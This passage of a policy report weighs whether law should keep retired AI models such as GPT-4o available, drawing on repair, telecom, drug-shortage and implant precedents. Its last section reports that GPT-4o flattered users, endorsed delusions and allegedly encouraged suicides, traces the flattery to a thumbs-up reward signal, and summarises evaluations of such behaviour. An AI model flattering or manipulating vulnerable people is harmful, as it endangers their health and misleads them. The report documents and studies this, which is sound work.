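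A game is also much easier to leave in a working state than a hosted model. Most games already run largely on the player's computer, and sometimes the publisher only has to remove an online check. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the equivalent would be to give users the weights. That makes the Commission's argument about trade secrets stronger for AI than for games. A publisher that releases the server software for a discontinued game gives away little that it still sells, while a provider's old weights could help competitors build their own products.

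Many users could not run a model's weights even if the provider released them. AB 1921 addressed a similar problem by counting the release of server software with extra hardware requirements as a remedy only if the hardware was "reasonably attainable". An ordinary household could not reasonably obtain the hardware for the largest models, although a university or a cloud company might.

Security is also a bigger concern with models than with games. A neglected game server can expose its players to hackers or abuse, but a capable model can also harm people who have never used it, for example by helping someone break into a computer network. A provider that has handed over the weights can no longer block such requests. The Commission treated security as a supporting reason for games, but for the most capable AI models it could be reason enough to refuse.

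The organisers of the European initiative argued that a game is a creative work and that one game can't simply replace another. Most software companies can replace one AI model with another, but companion users often feel that they can't, and a researcher checking an old result needs the exact model. These two groups are in much the same position as the players of The Crew, but they may have a better claim because they don't have a copy of the model, while the players still had their copies of the game.

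The proposals for informing buyers are easier to apply to AI models, because they don't depend on who owns the product or where it runs. European consumer authorities told the Commission that buyers should know a game's expected lifespan before they pay. Anthropic and Google already publish earliest retirement dates for many models, but they do so in documents written for developers. Putting that date in the menu where users choose a model, and showing a warning there 60 days before the model is retired, would cost a provider little. It would also reach people who never read company blogs or release notes.

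## What do right-to-repair and end-of-support rules show?

Right-to-repair laws require makers to help people fix products they own. End-of-support rules deal with how long makers supply security fixes and whether buyers know when the fixes will stop. Both put duties on a company after a sale, as a continued-access duty for AI models would. But neither kind of law would have kept GPT-4o running, and parts of the end-of-support rules weigh against such a duty. Telling buyers an end date is the requirement that would be easiest to apply to AI models.

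### What makers owe people who want a repair

The California Legislature's *Right to Repair Act* (SB 244, 2023) covers phones, laptops and various home appliances. The EU's Directive 2024/1799 covers consumer products, such as fridges and smartphones, that already have repairability requirements under other EU laws. Member states had to apply it from 31 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*. The table gives the main terms, using the final text of the directive from the Council of the EU.

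| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 July 2024, to products first made and sold since July 2021 | 31 July 2026 |
| Main duty | Supply parts, tools and manuals to owners and independent repairers | Repair the product when a consumer asks |
| How long | 3 years after the maker last produced the model, or 7 if its wholesale price is $100 or more | Until the repairability requirements for that product expire |
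| Price | The best terms that authorised repairers get, with manuals and software tools free | Free or "reasonable" |
| When the duty falls away | The maker provides an equivalent or better replacement free | Repair is impossible |

SB 244 is mostly a rule about equal treatment. It applies only if the maker already supplies parts, tools and manuals to authorised repairers or does the repairs itself, and it doesn't force a maker to sell parts it no longer provides to anyone. It doesn't require makers to hand over source code, and it excludes games consoles.

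A similar rule for AI would require a provider still running a model for some customers to offer it to others on comparable terms. That would have helped some GPT-4o users in February 2026, when OpenAI was still serving the model to business customers and developers. This rule would burden the provider less than a duty to keep a model in service, because the provider would be running the model anyway. However, the right would end once the provider switched the model off for everyone, which it might do sooner to escape the rule.

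The EU directive is stricter. A maker can't refuse a repair for "purely economic reasons", such as the cost of spare parts. It also can't use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repairs unless it has a legitimate reason, such as protecting intellectual property. This is the best precedent in repair law for continued access, because a company may have to work on an old product when it would rather not. But the maker can charge the consumer for the work, and its duty is to repair products it has already sold. It can stop making a fridge at any time, even if people still want to buy it.

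Makers don't always comply with these rules. *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules, 80% of Smartphones Still Lack Required Repair Information* (Opsomer, 2026) examines a duty that has applied to phones since 20 June 2025. Opsomer has an interest in the subject because he works for iFixit, which sells repair parts, but 80% is a high failure rate for a duty that only involves publishing information. Cost is another obstacle. Euronews' *Right to repair* (2026) reported in September that the price of parts and services was putting Europeans off repairs, though the directive had then applied for only six weeks.

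A notice rule for AI would be about as easy to follow as the duty to publish repair information, though companies could perhaps ignore it just as easily. Under California's law, public authorities can seek $1,000 a day for a first violation and $5,000 a day for the third and any later ones, which might be enough to matter to a large company.

### Stating when support will end

The UK requires makers of connected products to say how long they will provide security updates. Its *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) came into force on 29 April 2024. Under them, the "defined support period" is a minimum length of time with an end date. The maker chooses the period, so a short one is lawful as long as buyers can find out about it. *European Tech Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, adds that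 makers must show the period on certain online offers and promptly publish any extension.

The United States has no general duty of this kind. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), FTC staff tested what shoppers there can find out about 184 connected products, from light bulbs to blood glucose monitors. They spent up to three minutes on each product's web page and up to three more searching Google.

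The web pages for 163 of the products (89%) gave no support period or end date. Google searches turned up the information for 43 of those, but neither method worked for the other 120, or 65% of all the products. For 30 of the 43, the information was on the maker's own website, often in the help section, but not on the product page. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but other pages on the same site showed that one device would lose software support in 2028 and the other had stopped getting security updates in 2021.

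The staff chose not to open linked manuals or warranties because few shoppers would read them, so some makers may have disclosed more than these figures show. Similarly, few ChatGPT or Claude subscribers are likely to see retirement dates that appear only in documentation for developers.

The survey covered a country without a disclosure duty, so it can't show whether one works, but it suggests that most makers won't volunteer the information. The FTC staff also argued that it can be deceptive for a maker to imply that a product will keep working and not say how long the necessary updates will last. A provider would come close to this if it used a particular model to sell annual subscriptions while planning to retire that model within the year.

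### A five-year minimum

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a minimum support period as well as a stated end date. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a maker must set a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. During that period the maker must fix security flaws, normally for free. It must also tell buyers the month and year in which support will end. Makers have had to report serious security problems since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

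EU rules for smartphones and tablets count from a later date. A maker that issues operating-system updates must keep them available for free until at least five years after it stops selling the model. California counts from the end of production, which also protects people who buy late. The equivalent date for an AI model would be the day the provider stops accepting new users. Google closed Gemini 2.5 Pro to new users on 18 September 2026 and retired it 74 days later.

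Whether the Cyber Resilience Act would cover an AI product depends on how people access it. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes is not binding, generally treats software that runs remotely as outside the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a phone app is covered, but a web application that people use only through a browser usually isn't. The Act does cover remote processing that an installed product needs to work, if the product's maker developed the processing or is responsible for it.

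ChatGPT's phone app is therefore probably a covered product, and OpenAI's models are probably part of it. The Act wouldn't cover the same models when someone uses ChatGPT in a browser. If another company's app uses a model through OpenAI's API, the app would be covered but the model probably wouldn't be, because the app's maker didn't develop it.

Even where the Act applies, it would not guarantee five years with a particular model. A provider could argue that nobody expects to use one for that long, because Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months and Google is retiring Gemini 4 Argon nine weeks after its general release. This argument is circular, since people expect short lives partly because providers retire models so quickly. The Act offers some protection against it: makers must consider "reasonable user expectations", and the Commission can set minimum support periods for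 types of product whose makers choose inadequate ones. But a recital (an explanatory note in the Act's preamble) suggests that support can be shorter for subscription software that people can no longer use once they stop paying, which includes most chatbot plans.

### Paying for longer: Windows 10

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, about ten years after releasing it. PCs running it kept working but would get no more security fixes unless their owners joined the Extended Security Updates programme. In July 2026, Gelling wrote in *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support* that "hundreds of millions of people" could benefit from the programme. The software company ControlUp found that one in four consumer PCs lacked the hardware to upgrade directly to Windows 11, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates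 to October 2026*.

Microsoft at first planned to charge all consumers for the extra year of Windows 10 security updates, then added free options in June 2025. *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* lists three ways to enroll: paying $30 once, spending 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points, or syncing the PC's settings for free.

The consumer group Euroconsumers objected to these conditions and cited the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest digital platforms use their power. Microsoft then made the updates free across the European Economic Area until October 2026 and dropped the syncing requirement there, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 support extended free in the EU*. European users got better terms because of a law on market power rather than product support. AI users would find it harder to use this law unless the EU applied it to their provider's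 chatbot.

On 25 June 2026, Microsoft extended its consumer programme for Windows 10 security updates worldwide to 12 October 2027, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft extends Windows 10 ESU through October 2027* (2026). It edited a support page and made no announcement. Until then, only business customers could buy a second year, at $122 per device, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft quietly extends Windows 10 security updates to 2027*.

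The extension helped people who still had Windows 10, but it came too late for anyone who had already replaced a working PC to meet the earlier deadline. Retell AI had likewise moved its customers off Gemini 2.5 Flash before Google postponed the shutdown. A late extension also makes people doubt the next deadline.

Paid extensions look like a natural compromise for AI, and OpenAI already sells some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. But Microsoft had to write the Windows 10 fixes for its business customers anyway, so it could give them to households at little extra cost. An AI provider has to pay for computing every time someone uses an old model, so it is less able to make extensions free when users complain.

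### Repair law assumes that the user has the product

Repair law helps people fix products they mostly still have, such as a phone with a broken screen. A user who loses access to a hosted model has no part of it left to repair. SB 244 excludes source code, which suggests that repair laws are far from requiring companies to release model weights.

The comparison works better for a device that relies on a hosted model, such as a talking toy. The buyer owns the toy, but it stops talking if the model disappears and the maker doesn't replace it. The FTC staff worried about cases like this, in which a company advertises a feature and then fails to provide the updates that keep it working. The legal pressure would fall on the toy's maker, not the model's provider. The maker could switch to another model, which would satisfy most buyers but perhaps not a child attached to the toy's personality.

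Makers of connected devices that rely on AI models could become allies of users who want longer notice before a model is retired. The Cyber Resilience Act may require a maker to support a connected toy for five years, and the maker might have to change the toy's model several times in that period. It would therefore have good reason to demand firm retirement dates from the model's supplier.

### Support law often favours replacement

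Support rules exist to keep products secure, and often the cheapest way to do that is to move everyone to a newer version. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that has released a substantially modified version of its software can stop fixing older versions, as long as their users can get the latest one for free and don't have to pay to adapt the hardware and software they use it with. If a product doesn't meet the Act's security requirements, the maker must correct it or, where appropriate, withdraw or recall it, even during the support period.

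Providers could use both rules to argue against continued access. They could say that a newer model is the supported version of the old one, and that keeping the old one in service would be less safe. The safety claim would need evidence. SB 244 would give them a third argument, because its duties end when the maker provides an equivalent or better replacement for free.

However, these exceptions have conditions that would also protect AI users. If the law let providers retire a model only when switching to its replacement cost customers nothing, Google's replacement of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed that condition for customers who had to change their code. The condition that a replacement be "equivalent or better" is harder to apply. SB 244 doesn't define the phrase, and although two washing machines may be easy to compare, Xu and Wu found that a model with a better average score can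 still be reliably worse on some questions.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers should also supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, which helps people who want security without other changes. Similarly, an AI provider can sometimes leave an old model unchanged and add a filter that blocks dangerous requests. But further training to remove a fault in the model itself may also change behaviour that users wanted to keep.

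Finally, the Act allows makers to keep public archives of old software versions if they warn users about the risks of unsupported software, but it doesn't require archives. An archive would be more useful to researchers than updates.

### What a stated date would do for AI users

Requiring providers to state an end date avoids most of these difficulties. The rule works whether or not the user has a copy, nobody has to decide whether two models are equivalent, and the provider chooses the date. Anthropic's schedule already resembles the UK system. The company doesn't expect to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so a developer who starts using it in December 2026 can plan on about 11 months of service.

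The UK rules differ from Anthropic's practice in two important ways. The UK definition refers to updates that "will be provided", while Anthropic gives only an expectation. UK makers must also show the period to people deciding whether to buy, not just to developers.

Users need a stated minimum support period and notice of the actual retirement. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires makers to state the end date of support at purchase and, where feasible, to notify users when support has ended. For a hosted model, the second notice would have to come much earlier, because users can't keep running an unsupported copy while they look for a replacement.

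Disclosure alone wouldn't make models last longer. Google could still retire a model after nine weeks under a UK-style rule if it hadn't promised longer support at launch. But a hospital that knew the promised support period could choose a different model before spending months on validation, and someone looking for a long-term companion would know how little time the provider was promising.

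## When does law delay the withdrawal of a service or medicine people rely on?

A hosted model is more like a telephone line than a game or a fridge, because the user has nothing left to repair once the company shuts it off. American law sometimes makes a company wait before withdrawing a service or medicine, usually for months rather than years. In at least one case, people who depended on a product for their sight had no such protection.

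### Telephone companies need permission to leave

Since 1943, section 214 of the US Communications Act has required telephone companies to get permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) explains that the agency normally gives permission unless customers would be left without the service or a reasonable substitute, or the public would suffer in some other way.

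It became harder to say what a reasonable substitute was when companies began replacing copper landlines with internet and mobile calls. Many burglar alarms and medical monitors, for example, were designed to dial out over a copper line. In 2016 the FCC introduced an "adequate replacement test". A company passed if it could show that a single new service:

- performed about as well as the old one, was available as reliably and covered the same area
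- gave proper access to 911, the emergency number
- worked with important equipment and applications.

The FCC said in its 2016 order that it wanted customers to have a "substantially similar" experience after the change. A company could test its network against fixed limits for delay and lost data, or argue that the network was good enough overall despite missing one of those limits. It could not rely on the combined strengths of several services, because the FCC thought customers should not have to "mix and match".

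The test was voluntary. A company that passed could get automatic approval on the 31st day, while one that didn't take it faced a slower review under an older five-factor test.

Hardly anyone used the new test. AT&T filed the first application under it in 2024, nearly eight years after the FCC adopted it, and had spent several months on the performance testing. Companies used a simpler test, added in 2018, only eight times in almost seven years.

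### How far the FCC relaxed the test

In March and May 2025, FCC staff suspended the single-service requirement and the detailed testing rules for two years. In March 2026, the FCC abolished both and replaced them with a list of five acceptable substitutes: internet calling over a provider's own network; mobile service, if the National Broadband Map shows coverage at a fairly low minimum speed; a voice service backed by certain federal subsidies; a service the company has already offered for 60 days; and a widely available service from another provider.

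A company still has to apply, and it must tell customers what alternatives they have and how to object. But it no longer has to show that an internet or mobile service gives them a similar experience.

The FCC's main reason was the cost of serving a shrinking number of customers. Carr (2026) said in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that one company was spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines. According to Broadband Breakfast's *ISPs Want to Continue to Discontinue Copper Service*, Verizon told the FCC that part of its network could serve 12 million locations but only 277,000 (2.3%) used the service. The older companies also no longer dominate the voice market, so their customers have more alternatives.

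The FCC also argued that mobile service is adequate because about 76% of adults live in homes without a landline, so "the market has thus spoken". This is weak evidence that mobile service is adequate for people who still have a landline. Some keep it out of habit, but others have a poor mobile signal or equipment that needs the line. The alarm industry told the FCC that five million installed alarm panels still used the old dialling method. The FCC replied that its 2016 compatibility requirement had always been due to expire in 2025.

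OpenAI's point that most people had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 had the same weakness, because we can learn little from it about the people who had not.

### What the permission requirement achieves

In practice, section 214 gives customers a delay and a chance to object, but rarely stops a withdrawal. In the five years before the March 2026 order, FCC staff took only 11 applications out of the automatic process, nine of them because of a government shutdown. They later approved all 11.

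Objections can still delay a withdrawal. Verizon's application to retire copper lines in nine states was due for automatic approval on 26 September 2026, but the FCC held it back after state regulators and local governments raised concerns. The FCC approved it two months later, as Neenan (2026) reported in *After Extended Review, FCC Approves Verizon Copper Retirement in Nine States*.

Regulators can also disagree about what an adequate substitute is. In June 2026 the FCC let AT&T begin ending copper service at more than 184,000 locations in California. The state has stricter standards for replacements and blocked the plan. *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reported on 20 November that the FCC had overridden those standards for AT&T. Ten days later, *California Sues FCC Over Copper Preemption Order* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state had sued. AT&T has proposed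 ending the service on or after 1 June 2027, according to *FCC Backs AT&T's Plan To Remove Copper Landlines In California* (Slashdot, 2026).

The 2016 test would work poorly for AI. Xu and Wu found uneven results, so a provider could rarely show that two models were "substantially similar" for every user. Several months of testing is also a long time for a model that may be in service for little more than a year. If a regulator accepted any newer model as a substitute, as the FCC now accepts most mobile services, the test would protect almost no one.

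The FCC's rules on "grandfathering" are more useful. A company that grandfathers a service stops selling it to new customers but keeps it running for existing ones. Since March 2025, companies have not needed to apply for permission to do this with old voice services. The March 2026 order made that change permanent and required companies to tell existing customers the earliest date on which they will seek to end the service, and what the alternatives are. Google gave existing users no such date when it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users.

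Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Approved to Discontinue Service at More Than 30% of Copper Footprint* reports that in November 2025 AT&T told one large group of customers that it might end their service from 15 November 2026. Those customers got a year's notice of a change that mostly requires them to accept a different kind of phone line, while Anthropic gives developers about 60 days to replace a model.

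### Medicines: notice to someone who can act on it

Drug makers can stop making a drug without permission, but they have to warn the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about most prescription drugs that keep people alive or that prevent or treat a debilitating condition. According to the FDA's *Drug Shortages* page on compliance, the maker must report a permanent discontinuance, or an interruption likely to disrupt supply, six months ahead. If that is impossible, it must report as soon as it can, and no later than five business days after production stops.

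A maker that fails to report faces a mild sanction, a letter of non-compliance from the FDA. AgencyIQ's *FDA guidance clarifies requirements for reporting drug shortages, building on pandemic-era approach* calls this "effectively a public shaming process" with "no apparent penalties".

Even so, many companies report. *Drug Shortages CY 2025*, the FDA's annual report to Congress, counts 1,424 notifications from 167 makers in 2025 and only 11 letters of non-compliance since 2014. The agency says it helped prevent 330 shortages that year. Only four new shortages began in 2025, compared with 251 in 2011.

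The FDA credits early notification for part of the improvement. This is plausible but hard to verify, because the agency is judging its own work and gained other powers over the same period. The count of new shortages also leaves out old ones that continue. *Drug Shortages* (2025), by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, points out that the FDA cannot fix some economic causes of shortages, such as the weak incentive to make less profitable drugs.

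The rule probably works because the FDA can respond to a warning in ways that patients can't. It can ask other manufacturers to produce more, review their applications faster, or let hospitals use existing stock for longer. In 2025 it sped up 224 reviews.

No regulator could ask Google to make more of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but a regulator with six months' warning could find out who would be left without a usable replacement and press the provider to help them. For example, a regulator could have asked Google to keep the old model that the Canadian wellness app used until Google offered a newer one in Canada.

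Experience with drugs also suggests that a notice rule can work without large fines if the companies are few, visible and in regular contact with their regulator. The big AI providers are few and visible. But drug makers need the FDA to approve their products, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. AI providers don't depend on any one agency like that, so a letter from a regulator might worry them less.

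### A court order to keep selling a drug

In *New York v. Actavis*, a court went further and ordered Actavis to keep selling Namenda IR, an Alzheimer's drug that patients took twice a day. The company's exclusive rights to the drug were due to end in July 2015, when other companies could sell cheaper generic copies. Actavis had also launched Namenda XR, a once-a-day version with the same active ingredient and patents that ran to 2029, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Second Circuit Becomes First Court of Appeals to Address Pharmaceutical “Product Hopping”* (2015).

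Actavis planned to withdraw the old version before the generics arrived. New York's attorney general sued, and in December 2014 a judge ordered the company to keep the old drug on the market until after generic competitors entered. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the order in May 2015. Arnold & Porter's *Second Circuit Holds That Coercive “Product Hopping” Likely Violates Antitrust Law* (2015) notes that the Second Circuit was the first appeals court to consider this tactic.

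The court was concerned with competition, not with patients' attachment to the older drug. vLex's *Second Circuit Holds A Hard Switch Between Drugs Is An Unlawful Product Hop* explains that generic makers rely heavily on state laws that let pharmacists replace a branded drug with its generic equivalent. A generic copy of the twice-a-day drug was not equivalent to the once-a-day version. If Actavis had moved everyone to the new version before generics arrived, pharmacists could not have made the substitution, and few patients would have gone to the trouble of switching back.

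Lawyers call this a "hard switch". In a "soft switch", the company promotes the new version but keeps selling the old one. The law firm Mintz quotes the court as saying that "neither product withdrawal nor product improvement alone is anticompetitive". The likely violation was that a monopolist did both in a way that shut out rivals and forced customers to move to the new version.

Both times OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it made a hard switch, although after the first it restored the model for paying users. The removals probably resemble Actavis only in being hard switches.

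First, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other and with companies that publish open weights. A user could argue that the relevant market is GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI controls completely. Courts sometimes define markets narrowly, and Kim's finding that only 8% of migrations went to another company's model might help to show that customers are locked in, but they might equally have stayed because it was convenient. A court is unlikely to treat a single model as a market when customers can use rival models for the same work.

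The other reason is that no rival was about to sell a cheap copy of GPT-4o. Actavis's withdrawal would have blocked generic drugs that were due within months. OpenAI keeps the model's weights secret, and rivals have no set date after which they may copy them, so retiring the model did not keep out an equivalent product.

The reasoning would fit better if one provider dominated a specialised market and withdrew an old model just before a compatible rival appeared. Even then, the remedy would be short, since Actavis had to keep selling only for months, until competitors could serve its customers.

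### Argus II: an implant with nobody to support it

The Argus II gave limited sight to people blinded by a disease of the retina. A camera mounted on glasses sent images to a processor worn by the user, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. Its American maker, Second Sight, decided in 2019 to stop making the device and concentrate on a brain implant. In March 2020 the company ran short of money and laid off most of its staff.

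In 2022 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people had received Second Sight's implants and that patients had struggled to get help or information. One man's processor broke in 2020, and he had to look for a replacement through other patients and doctors. Another needed an MRI scan, but his doctors could not reach the company to ask about the implant. Second Sight said it could no longer provide the same level of support because of financial difficulties.

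These patients depended on the product more than almost any AI user depends on a model. No other company's processor worked with the electrodes in their eyes, and removing the implant meant more surgery. But the FDA's six-month rule applies to drugs, not to devices like this one, and it concerns production rather than help for existing users. No general American rule required an implant's maker to support it for as long as patients had it.

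Doctors, ethicists and patients have since proposed several reforms. Before the first operation, makers could set aside money or buy insurance to pay for long-term support. They could use standard connectors and parts so that another company could take over, or agree to release technical details if they go out of business. Patients could learn before surgery who would look after the device if the company closed.

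Most of these proposals would, sensibly, take effect before a company gets into trouble, because an order to continue the service does little when the company cannot pay its engineers. The same would be true of a small companion app that ran out of money, but not of a large provider that retires one model and keeps operating.

### When is there a good case for delay?

Four conditions seem to matter in these cases: people depend seriously on the product, they have no adequate substitute, few companies could supply one, and delaying withdrawal is a small burden compared with the harm it prevents. The FCC's rules weakened as substitutes and suppliers multiplied and the cost per customer rose. Actavis had the only version of its drug and was already making it, so a few more months of sales were a modest burden.

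These conditions are a guide to when intervention makes sense rather than to what the law will do. Argus II users met at least the first three and still had no protection. Four American cases are also a small sample. With that caution, the conditions can be applied to three kinds of AI user:

| Condition | Companion user | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious dependence | Yes, for some | Mainly financial | Yes, if errors could harm patients |
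| No adequate substitute | Often, in the user's own view | Rarely | Until it has validated one |
| Few suppliers | One for the model, many for companions | Several | Several, but fewer that meet its requirements |
| Low cost of delay | Disputed | For a short delay | For a delay with a clear end |

The case of someone who uses a model as a companion depends on how the substitute is judged. The FCC's 2016 approach looked at the customer's experience, so a model that no longer feels like the same companion would be a poor replacement. Under its 2026 approach, almost any capable chatbot would be good enough. The 2016 approach is fairer to people whose complaint is about the experience itself, and the distress people felt after losing companions is a reason to take that approach seriously.

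However, everyone agreed that Alzheimer's patients should have their medicine and that people should be able to call an ambulance. People don't agree that companion users are better off with the old model, and a delay might prolong a harmful attachment. Grandfathering existing users until a fixed end date would suit this uncertainty, because it would give them time to prepare without letting new users become attached to a model that is about to be retired.

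**Software companies** have a much weaker claim. Most can switch to another model with a few lines of code, and can choose a provider that promises longer notice. But a company with a requirement that no available replacement meets, like the Canadian developer, has a good argument for keeping the old model, but only until a suitable one arrives.

**The hospital** has the best case for a delay. It may have several replacements to choose from, but none is adequate until clinicians have checked it on the hospital's own records, and rushing would put patients at risk. The FCC similarly recognises that some small rural hospitals may need longer than its normal process allows before they lose a phone line.

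A provider could fairly object that the hospital chose a hosted model knowing it would not last, when it could have used an open-weights model and kept the same version indefinitely. The Argus II patients had no such choice once the implant was in place. The provider's objection is a good reason to limit the extension, for example to hospitals that started validating a replacement promptly, and only until they finish. It is a weaker reason to refuse any extension, because the hospital's patients did not choose the model.

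## Is it dangerous to keep older models in service?

Delaying a retirement keeps an old model running longer, so the case for delay is weaker if old models are dangerous. Providers can argue that an old model lacks the safety training its successors received, that people have had longer to find ways around its safeguards, and that staff must test and monitor every model in service. For GPT-4o, the evidence mostly supports the argument about safety training. But new models have their own dangers, and a provider can reduce some of an old model's risks without switching it off.

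### The update that OpenAI took back

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Its responses flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to its training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

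OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. The update's other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

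The fault was in the newest version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI fixed it by going back to an older one. A provider can do this if it keeps old versions ready to run. The episode also weakens the argument that a model should stay available because users like it. Users liked the faulty version in testing, so popularity is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### What the lawsuits allege

Complaints about GPT-4o continued after the rollback. Families and former users have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged suicides and delusions. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 12 of these suits so that one court could manage them together (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026).

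According to the petition to group the first eight cases, they all allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous and that OpenAI failed to test it properly or warn users. The petition lists the features that allegedly made people dependent: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy, constant encouragement to keep talking, and availability at any hour.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases with similar claims. One concerns a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, the plaintiffs say that months of manipulation by the chatbot led to psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

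The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The litigation is still at an early stage. In August the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix note that eight states' suits and an earlier one from Florida are proceeding separately in nine state courts.

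Another lawsuit, in federal court, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling addressed the overlap with the state cases, not whether OpenAI was at fault. No court appears to have decided yet whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of these deaths.

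The number of lawsuits doesn't show whether GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models. It was ChatGPT's default for so long that it would feature in many complaints even if it were no worse than the rest. Several of the alleged defects, such as memory and constant availability, are features of ChatGPT as a product, so retiring GPT-4o did not remove them.

### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o

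A fairer test is to give two models the same difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports such a test, in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each of more than 1,800 answers was desirable.

| Type of conversation | Answers reviewed | Fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
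| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the conversations and helped define a good answer. It picked hard cases, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

The result for emotional reliance also depends on a judgement about what users need. OpenAI trains its models to encourage people to seek human company. One sample answer to a lonely user describes the model as a supplement to the support people give, not a replacement for it. Most clinicians would probably approve, but some people who use models as companions would see it as the coldness they complained about.

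The conversations at issue are rare but involve many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

The GPT-5 in this comparison was an updated version from October, not the one that replaced GPT-4o on 7 August. In OpenAI's automated tests, the August version met the company's standard in 27% of difficult mental health conversations, and the October version met it in 92%. For emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%.

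OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the original GPT-5 reduced poor answers during mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The October update apparently delivered a larger gain. Most of that later improvement came from two months of extra work on a model already in service. Old models often lack recent safety training because the provider has stopped working on them, not because of their age.

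### What independent tests found

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-4o handles vulnerable users worse than its successors. The study used real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model wrote its own reply to every user message in 589 excerpts, most of them about 20 messages long. Another AI model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings.

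GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours at a rate of 50.3%, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. It was also the most sycophantic, at 35.5%, compared with about 21% for each of the other two. A regulator that assumed in 2024 that GPT-4o was safer than GPT-4 Turbo because it was newer would have been wrong on both measures. But GPT-4 Turbo discouraged users from harming themselves or others at a rate of only 13.2%, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

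The exact figures are uncertain. The transcripts came from only 18 people, and the AI judge agreed with human ratings about 78% of the time. The judge was GPT-5.1, which might favour the style of other recent OpenAI models. The researchers also chose conversations that had gone badly, most of them with GPT-4o. Still, the gap between 50% and 16% is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the models in ChatGPT itself as well as through the API. An AI model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour (sycophancy, reinforcing delusions, raising the emotional stakes and giving dangerous advice) and for helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful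 behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 was only slightly better at helpful behaviour.

Newer models do not improve on every measure. In Keeman and Keeman's panic attack scenario, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 out of 10 for safe advice, while the older GPT-4o scored 9.68. Among Anthropic's models, Moore and colleagues found that behaviours suggesting a personal relationship with the user rose from 13.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% for the larger and newer Opus 4.7.

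GPT-4o was therefore probably worse than its replacements for people at risk of delusions or self-harm. But the same tests don't support a general rule that older models are more dangerous than newer ones.

### Do old models become easier to attack?

The other two arguments for retirement have less evidence. It is plausible that people find more ways around a model's safeguards the longer it stays in service, because they share what they learn and its weights don't change. But the provider can learn the same tricks and add filters to block them.

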